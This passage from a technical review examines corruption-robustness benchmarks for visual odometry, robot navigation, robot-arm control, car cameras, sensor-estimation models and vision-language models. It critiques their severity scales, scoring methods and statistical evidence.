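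The image-space tests favour DPVO, and the geometry-aware tests favour DROID-SLAM. *Failure or Drift?* attributes the reversal to how realistic the corruptions are. That is plausible, but the two sets also contain different faults. The image-space set includes JPEG compression and pixelation, which have no geometry-aware version. A better test would simulate the same fog with and without distance information.

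The compound results suggest another explanation. DPVO outperformed DROID-SLAM at every tested level when brightness or contrast was changed alone. When both were changed together, DROID-SLAM did better at every level, although neither change depends on distance. Combining faults can therefore reverse the ranking without any improvement in geometry.

Thomas and colleagues then compared the compound results with real recordings from 4Seasons, a driving dataset. The table shows DPVO's error minus DROID-SLAM's, so a positive number means DROID-SLAM had the lower error.

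| Simulated condition | Difference (m) | Real condition | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with contrast | 17.96 | Rainy afternoon | 16.40 |
| Fog with contrast | 2.27 | Winter morning | 5.15 |
| Brightness with contrast | 5.51 | Cloudy evening | −10.85 |

The systems ranked in the same order as in the simulation in rain and winter, but in the reverse order in the evening. DPVO did better in the simple brightness and contrast tests, so those tests would have correctly predicted the evening result. Two matches out of three are weak evidence, since coin tosses would produce at least two matches half the time.

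The real recordings followed different routes from the simulated one, with different cameras and traffic, so the route may have affected which system did better in some comparisons. Even on clean KITTI video, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another. The simulated tests used one route and one run per condition, and the 33 geometry-aware comparisons cover only seven effects at different strengths. Severity levels also did not reliably indicate difficulty. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 to 88 metres as simulated rain increased from level 1 to level 5.

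### Navigation with colour and depth

*NavTrust* tests seven robot navigation systems that follow directions in everyday language or search for a named object in simulated buildings. It applies eight faults to the colour camera: motion blur, low light with and without noise, spatter, flare, defocus, an object stuck to the lens, and blackouts of random frames. It applies four to the depth sensor: noise, missing readings, *multipath* errors (echoes from light that bounces off several surfaces) and coarse rounding.

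The table shows success rates in percent under two of the depth faults.

| System | Clean | Noise | Multipath |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56 | 53 | 53 |
| WMNav | 55 | 49 | 47 |
| L3MVN | 50 | 2 | 34 |
| VLFM | 50 | 0 | 27 |

VLFM was the most robust system under colour faults, keeping 94 percent of its clean success rate on average, but the least robust under depth noise. A benchmark that tested only the colour camera would have ranked it first. NavTrust attributes the weakness to bad depth readings distorting the map of free space. Noise can also add false obstacles to such a map, and these may remain after the bad readings have gone.

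Depth sensing can help when the colour camera fails. Random blackouts lowered the success rates of three systems without depth by 22 to 27 percentage points. Of the systems that use depth, ETPNav lost 15 points and L3MVN lost none.

NavTrust also compared two ways of training ETPNav on corrupted images: drawing a new fault for every frame, or keeping one fault for a whole trial. Lasting faults worked slightly better on average. The system kept 92 percent of its clean success under colour faults and 72 percent under depth faults, compared with 89 and 67 percent when faults changed every frame. Training with lasting faults raised success under motion blur from 52 to 66 percent, but lowered it under random blackouts from 58 to 52 percent. The drop under blackouts makes sense, because the blackouts in the test affect individual frames.

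The results of a small laboratory trial on a wheeled robot agreed with the simulation. Uni-NaVid, which uses only colour input, failed to reach the goal in noisy low light and during blackouts. ETPNav reached it but needed 50 and 52 steps respectively, compared with 25 in clean conditions. Corruption training reduced these to 42 and 46. These differences could be due to chance, because there is only one step count per condition.

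### Robot arms with missing or outdated images

Robot arms often use two cameras, one watching the scene and one on the wrist. A *vision-language-action model* takes their images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In about 196,000 simulated trials, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests three of these models and three *world-action models*, which also predict how the scene will change. The simulated faults include brief bursts of noise or blackness, a camera view that is missing for the whole trial, and one that is delayed, frozen or replayed. The table gives success rates in percent.

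| Model | Normal | Brief corruption | Missing view | Outdated view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 76.4 | 29.3 | 24.0 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 70.9 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 82.8 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 81.3 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 67.9 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 86.0 | 18.0 | 16.6 |

The six models' ranking under brief corruption is almost the reverse of their ranking under outdated views, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but someone who tested only brief corruption would have chosen the model that copes worst with outdated camera views.

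A model can have a high success rate without good vision. Most of the models still succeeded in more than 90 percent of trials when the software hid the object they had to pick up. They may have learned where the object usually is, which would not help in a different kitchen.

Still-image benchmarks cannot detect an outdated image, because the frozen frame itself is sharp and clean. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen images with black ones. When the wrist camera failed at the start of a trial, π0.5 succeeded in 21 percent of trials with a black image and in none with a frozen one. With a frozen image, the arm also displaced other objects in 43 percent of trials (5 percent with a black image) and pressed hard on something for a sustained period in 36 percent (0 percent with a black image).

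The arm's commands show how this happens. For the first 20 steps after the wrist image froze, they pointed in almost the same direction as in a normal trial. By steps 50 to 79, their direction had almost no relation to the normal one. The arm had moved by then, but the image still showed its starting position.

Black images were sometimes worse than frozen ones. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4 percent of trials with a black image and 2 percent with a frozen one. Each figure comes from 150 trials, so the difference is only about three drops.

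Several of these studies included tests on physical robots. Suh and colleagues ran ten trials per condition on a WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. With π0.5, the arm succeeded in all ten normal trials, nine with a black scene camera, five with a frozen scene camera, and none when the wrist camera was black or frozen. The wrist camera was therefore critical both in simulation and on the physical arm. With a black scene camera, however, the simulated success rate was only 29 percent, far below the nine in ten on the physical arm. Two of those nine successes also involved contact with something other than the target.

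*LIBERO-VPro* adds 200 trials on a Franka arm, with two models and two tasks. Both models again did badly when a camera view was missing, while the effect of outdated images varied with the task and the model. If the trials were divided evenly, each combination of model, task and condition would have about ten or fewer.

Physical trials sometimes use faults added by software. Software can imitate a black or frozen image almost perfectly, so the trials above are good tests of those faults. Blur and darkness are harder to imitate. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), researchers dimmed a real room and then added artificial noise to the camera streams. π0.5 failed all 40 trials, but succeeded in 33 when a network repaired the images. With blur added by software, the same method raised successes from 3 to 35 out of 40. How far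 the blur result can be trusted depends on how closely the software blur matches blur from a moving arm.

### Camera failures in cars

Ceccarelli and Secci list 26 ways a vehicle camera can fail and whether each would alter the image or leave the car without one. They then simulated 130 versions of these failures on KITTI images and tested six object detectors on the altered images.

Most scratches and dirt did little harm. Uncorrected *chromatic aberration*, in which the lens focuses colours at slightly different points and leaves coloured fringes, was far worse. Even its milder form, without added blur, cut the average precision of the FastBox detector from 87 to 23 percent. Photographers would consider coloured fringes a minor flaw, so how bad a fault looks to people is a poor guide to how much it affects a detector.

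They also ran a simulated car that steered by a single camera. It completed 150 trips without camera faults and 150 with each of 17 faults, for about 80 hours of driving. The car collided 4 times without faults, 5 times with one dead pixel and 6 times with faint banding. Noise, strong blur, condensation, a broken lens and a black image were the most harmful faults.

The driving tests show effects that detection scores don't measure. Most collisions happened in turns, where the car needs an accurate path as well as a view of what is ahead. Even with a black image, the car completed some straight trips by driving ahead. In other trips, it stopped for another vehicle and never restarted, which counted as a failure but not as a collision. The faults therefore rank differently by failed trips than by collisions.

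The broken lens was also among the worst faults for driving, although detectors tolerated most broken lenses. The driving test used a smaller image and only one of the 16 scratch patterns, so the closed loop may not explain the whole difference.

### When one of two sensors fails

Two of the six detectors used stereo cameras, and Ceccarelli and Secci simulated faults in only one camera of each pair. The second camera helped against flare, which lowered these detectors' scores by at most 13 points, but it did not help against chromatic aberration. Under the milder form without blur, Disp R-CNN's score for finding cars in the flat image fell from 90 to 80 percent, while its score for placing them in 3D fell from 58 to 2 percent. Stereo vision calculates distance from small differences between two pictures, so a second camera does not protect against a fault that disrupts this comparison.

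Many cars combine cameras with *lidar*, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Oei and colleagues note that corruption benchmarks already exist for lidar and other 3D sensing. A test of the combined system needs four conditions: no fault, a camera fault, a lidar fault, and both faults together. If either sensor alone is enough to detect a pedestrian, single faults will seem harmless, and the danger will appear only when both sensors are faulty.

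Designers also have to decide how often both sensors fail at once. Suppose each is faulty 1 percent of the time. If the faults are independent, both are faulty 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's faulty time comes from fog that affects both, that rises to at least 0.1 percent.

The simulated fog should also be the same for both sensors. Light from an object crosses the fog once on its way to the camera, but a laser pulse crosses it twice. With the fog formula from the first section and β at 0.02 per metre, 37 percent of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera, while the laser echo has roughly 14 percent of the strength it would have without fog. Drawing severity levels separately for the two sensors would break this relationship between the two losses.

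Timing faults can disrupt a pair of sensors even when both deliver perfect data. If a vehicle is moving at 15 metres per second, a lidar reading that arrives a tenth of a second late places a stationary object 1.5 metres from where the camera shows it.

### The same choices for other sensors

Tests of non-image sensors require the same decisions about severity, scores and duration. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuViS-C, a benchmark for models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from other readings, such as tyre temperature from a car's speed and steering. It covers nine datasets, including air quality, batteries and heart rate. The benchmark applies ten faults, including constant offsets, drift, noise and stuck readings, to one sensor at a time at 20 severity levels.

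To compare such different sensors, the benchmark measures most faults in standard deviations of each sensor's normal readings, up to three. This puts every dataset on the same scale but doesn't show how likely a fault of that size is. An error of three standard deviations might be common for a cheap microphone and almost impossible for a good thermometer.

The first two scores, also used for object detection, are the average error under faults and that average divided by the clean error. On heart rate, the second score makes a model called ModernTCN look fragile because faults more than doubled its error, to 5.3 beats per minute. A model trained to resist attacks looks robust because its error rose by only 18 percent, to 15.4 beats per minute, but it was less accurate with clean sensors than ModernTCN was with faulty ones.

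A third score records the lowest severity at which any single fault makes a model no better than always predicting the average value. This score can identify failures that are not visible in an average score. The best model varied between datasets. ModernTCN had the lowest average error under faults for heart rate and the highest for tyre temperature.

MuViS-C has its own version of the problem with independent frames. Each model receives a short window of readings, and the simulated drift starts from zero at the beginning of every window:

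$$\tilde x_t=x_t+3s\,\frac{t}{T-1}$$

where *s* is the severity from 0 to 1 and *t* counts the *T* readings in the window. A real sensor that has drifted for a week starts each window already wrong, which looks more like a constant offset with a slight slope.

Brandt and colleagues also tested replacing a faulty sensor's readings with their usual average once a monitor detects the fault. For a model trained with randomly removed sensors, error was then only 3.4 percent higher than with clean data. That result depends on the monitor catching every fault, and slow drift is hard to catch because each reading still looks normal.

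## Models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. LAION-C limits the answer to one of 16 classes, but most tests of these models ask varied questions about what a picture shows. On those tests, a right answer doesn't prove that the model could see what the question was about.

### What the model receives

Some models shrink every picture to one fixed size before encoding it, while others cut a large picture into tiles and keep most of its resolution. Suppose a photograph is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 16-pixel motion streak across lettering 20 pixels high. A model that shrinks it to 384 pixels wide receives a 3-pixel streak and letters 4 pixels high, which would be unreadable even without blur. A model that tiles the photograph receives the full streak, and the blur makes some letters unreadable that it could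 otherwise have read. Shrinking has the advantage with noise, because it usually averages much of the noise away, while tiling leaves it unchanged. Two models given the same file can therefore receive different corruptions, so a benchmark should record the size at which each model encodes the image.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, expected tiling to help against blur. The test compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a tiling model compressed to 4-bit numbers, with SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model with a fixed-resolution encoder. Of 100 pictures that both models had handled correctly, each model failed on 3 after they were blurred. Three failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6 to 8.5 percent, so the result doesn't show whether tiling helps. The blur was also mild. Its nominal spread was 2 pixels, but the 5 by 5 kernel cut off the tails and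 reduced the spread to about 1.3 pixels.

### Answering without the image

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 60 of them from the text alone, such as "What colour is the ripe banana?" With clear pictures it also gets 36 of the other 40 right, so its accuracy is 96 percent. If a corruption then destroys all the useful information in the pictures, the model still answers the 60 and guesses 10 of the other 40 correctly. Its accuracy is now 70 percent, which looks like moderate robustness even though the model can no longer learn anything from the pictures.

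*VLM-RobustBench* deals with this by testing every model without images as well. Saxena and colleagues define *visual gain* as clean accuracy minus accuracy without the image, and divide the loss from corruption by it:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}$$

In the example this is (96 − 70)/(96 − 70), or 100 percent, which correctly shows that the image no longer contributes anything. *ChEF* (2023), an earlier evaluation framework, subtracts only the accuracy expected from random guessing. By that measure the model appears to keep (70 − 25)/(96 − 25), or 63 percent, of its ability.

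A model that gets no image may refuse to answer, which makes the baseline too low and the visual gain too high. A plain grey picture keeps the input format the same but can prompt the same refusal. A picture from another question avoids this, though it may mislead the model into a wrong answer. Running more than one of these baselines would show how much the choice affects the visual gain.

A model's answers can also make its vision look more robust than it is. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) added noise, blur and snow to photographs and measured performance at several stages between the image encoder and the final answer. The damage to the visual features only partly carried through to the answers, because the models made poor use of those features even when the photographs were clean.

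### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues applied 42 corruptions at three severity levels, plus seven on-or-off changes such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open models and based their main comparison on the nine that answer without a long chain of reasoning. The largest has 30 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do.

The questions are sampled from two existing tests: 869 from MMBench, which covers general perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with ten options. Average accuracy on clean images was 88 percent on MMBench and 36 percent on MMMU-Pro. Without images, it was about 42 and 24 percent. Because images helped much more on MMBench, a loss should be compared with how much the images contributed on each test. The strongest zoom blur lowered accuracy by about 12 points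 on MMBench and 9 on MMMU-Pro, which was a quarter of the images' contribution on MMBench and more than three-quarters on MMMU-Pro.

The table shows the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, at the low, middle and high levels for two families of three models each.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
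| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and suggest that resampling and warping disturb the small patches into which the encoders divide a picture. The losses are real, but the test's settings probably explain part of the contrast with noise and compression. The strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 10 percent of the brightness range, only slightly more than the mildest level in the ImageNet-C code. The strongest JPEG setting is quality 20, close to ImageNet-C's mildest setting of 25. Noise and compression might look more harmful at ImageNet-C's upper levels.

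The steep losses from upsampling are also odd, because smoothly enlarging a picture destroys almost nothing, and a model that shrinks it again should receive nearly the original. The listed enlargement factors are 1.5, 3 and 6. If the software then cropped the picture back to its original size, only 44, 11 and 3 percent of its area would remain, which would explain the losses without any special weakness to resampling. Alternatively, the enlarged files may have exceeded the models' input limits. Anyone using this result to choose an image-resizing method should first check what the code does.

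Some of the on-or-off changes also alter the correct answer. Mirroring a picture lowered scores on MMBench by 6.9 points, but it also swaps left and right and reverses any writing. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points, but it turns a red bus cyan, so a model that calls the bus cyan is describing the picture correctly.

Glass blur did the most damage at its lowest level. It shuffles nearby pixels and then smooths the result, and the only setting listed for it is the amount of smoothing. If the shuffling stays the same, a higher level may hide more of the specks that the shuffling creates. More generally, the loss failed to rise steadily with severity for 30 percent of model and corruption pairs on MMBench and 56 percent on MMMU-Pro. Even a reversal of a single question counts as a failure, so some of these failures must be due to chance.

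### Harmful and helpful flips

A drop in accuracy is the share of answers that corruption turns from right to wrong (*harmful flips*) minus the share it turns from wrong to right (*helpful flips*). In the four-option example, guessing turns 27 of the 36 right answers wrong and one of the four wrong answers right, for a net loss of 26. Helpful flips therefore don't necessarily mean that a corruption made anything clearer.

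Saxena and colleagues report both kinds as a percentage of all questions.

| Severity | Harmful, MMBench | Helpful, MMBench | Harmful, MMMU-Pro | Helpful, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| High | 6.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

On MMMU-Pro, mild corruption lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points but changed whether the answer was right on nearly 4 percent of the questions, or about 21 of 532 for one model in one setting. If each of those answers was equally likely to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the net change would typically be between four and five questions, or 0.9 points. A loss of 0.4 points in a single run therefore can't be distinguished from chance.

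Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher than its clean score in 74 percent of the 133 MMMU-Pro settings. The paper takes this as evidence that the model hardly uses the images, and the model's visual gain of 7.1 points, the smallest, supports this. But every setting is compared with the same clean score, so a clean score that was slightly low by chance would produce the same pattern.

Paired scoring has to include the questions that a model first got wrong. Erol kept only pictures that both models had handled correctly, so no answer could change from wrong to right. A harmless change that made a few borderline answers switch at random would then look damaging.

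### Confidence and the choice of questions

A model can keep its answer while becoming less sure of it. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called Bench-C to measure this. It has 849 multiple-choice questions, 19 corruptions and five severity levels, and they ran it on 13 models that reveal the probability *p* they give to each option. The gap between confidence and correctness is

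$$C=\big|\,z-\max_k p_k\,\big|$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90 percent confidence has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong answer given with the same confidence has a gap of 0.9.

| Answer on clean image | Answer on corrupted image | Share of cases (%) | Average change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9 | +0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0 | +0.679 |
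| Wrong | Right | 4.8 | −0.516 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2 | −0.006 |

The two large changes follow almost automatically from the definition. If a model is 80 percent confident both times and its answer changes from right to wrong, the gap goes from 0.2 to 0.8. The first row contains the information that accuracy can't show. Answers that stayed right lost only a little support on average, though individual answers may have lost much more.

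Sui and colleagues combine the change in this gap with the change in how widely the probability is spread, and rank models by the result. Across the 13 models, the combined score correlates at 0.97 with accuracy loss alone, so the two rankings are similar, but they have different models at the top. Falcon2 lost the least accuracy, 4.0 points, while mPLUG-Owl3 had the best combined score. Qwen2.5-VL is last in both rankings because it lost 11.5 points, the most of any model, but it was still the most accurate under corruption, at 55.2 percent.

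The choice of questions also affects the results. The selection started from 4,000 questions and favoured those on which three small models changed their answers as severity rose. This removed questions that a model can answer whatever happens to the image, and increased the share about maps, charts and web pages. But answers also change when a model is guessing, and the 13 models got 48 percent of the selected questions wrong even on clean images. A better filter would keep questions that models answer correctly with the image and wrongly without it.

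The questions also need to depend on the detail that the fault removes. Blur can hide the number on a bus but leave its colour visible, so a test with only colour questions would miss the damage. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) use chemistry and mathematics questions, where losing one digit or one line of a molecule can change the answer. They found that high accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness. They also measure how varied a model's answers are, which can reveal a model that has started to give the same letter every time. Such a model would still score about 25 percent on four-option questions.

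### Refusals, hedging and lenient marking

A model that is allowed to answer freely can say that a picture is too blurred to tell, but most scoring methods count this as an error. Suppose that, on 100 blurred photographs of medicine packets, model A names 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, while model B names 65 correctly, 5 wrongly and asks for a better picture 30 times. Model A has the higher accuracy, but model B is much safer for a blind person who can't check the label. Benchmarks should report right, wrong and declined answers separately, and should do so for clean images too, because a model can avoid all mistakes by always declining.

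Hedged answers can also gain undeserved credit. Erol marked a free answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so "it could be a dog or a cat" would pass when the answer was "dog". A caption passed if it shared one meaningful word with the reference caption. The small model scored 92.2 percent by that rule and the far larger one 91.0 percent, but Erol warns against treating this as equal quality.

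### Photographs with real faults

In *R-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 33 types of corruption, grouped into seven steps from the scene to the model. For the first two steps, a camera on a wheeled robot took a sharp photograph of a scene, then another after the researchers changed the light, blocked the view or disturbed the camera. Software produced the faults in the other five steps. A language model scored free-form answers from 0 to 1, and five people answered the same questions for comparison.

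| Step | Source of the fault | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Physical capture | 0.578 | 0.625 |
| Camera | Physical capture | 0.572 | 0.602 |
| Conversion to digital | Software | 0.614 | 0.675 |
| Compression | Software | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| Transmission | Software | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| Decoding | Software | 0.620 | 0.708 |
| Enhancement | Software | 0.634 | 0.692 |

Most of the models scored lowest on the two captured steps. Li and colleagues think this is because training data include simulated faults but few real ones. But people also scored lowest there, so the captured photographs or their questions may simply be harder. GPT-4o trailed people by 0.03 to 0.05 on the captured steps and by 0.05 on average on the simulated ones. The evidence is mixed, because R-Bench also sorts the faults by appearance, and there the gap is widest, 0.533 against 0.629, for a group made up of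 bad lighting, obstacles and camera shake.

The models' ranking on camera faults differed more from their rankings on the other steps than those rankings differed from each other. This suggests that simulated tests are an incomplete guide to real faults, but the two kinds of test don't cover the same faults, such as blocked lenses in the captured images and scrambled blocks of pixels in the simulated ones. The scenes differ too, since many of the simulated images started as photographs from existing datasets.

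R-Bench scores are also hard to compare across severity levels, because each level has its own set of about 165 questions per task. A model can score higher at a more severe level because the questions are easier. Li and colleagues noticed such improvements and suggested that some corruptions help models to extract features. A paired score avoids this problem. For each question, it multiplies a mark for how well the answer on the sharp image matches the truth by a mark for how well the answer on the degraded image matches the answer on the sharp one. A model that repeats the same mistake on both images gets no credit. mPLUG-Owl3 ranked eleventh by ordinary score and third by the paired score.

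A later suite, *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also includes real photographs. It combines existing, newly taken and artificially edited pictures of scenes that are difficult for robots, such as those with glare, clutter or transparent objects. On pairs of original and edited pictures, the Qwen3.6 models' score fell from 64.3 to 40.1 percent, while the InternVL3.5 models' score went from 10.0 to 9.9 percent. The smaller drop doesn't show that the InternVL3.5 models are robust, because they failed on most of the original pictures and their score had little room to fall. The paper doesn't compare the edited pictures with real photographs of the same difficulty.

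*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (2025) measures how similar simulated motion blur is to real motion blur, using 4,913 pictures from RealBlur. The Fréchet inception distance to the really blurred pictures was 22.9 for the sharp pictures and 15.9 for those with simulated blur. The paper calls the simulation faithful, although it reduced the distance by less than a third. No model answered questions about these pictures, so the comparison doesn't show whether simulated blur predicts the effect of real blur on a model's answers. Researchers could test this with R-Bench's robot photographs by adding simulated faults of matching strength to the sharp pictures and checking whether they change the same answers as the real faults do.
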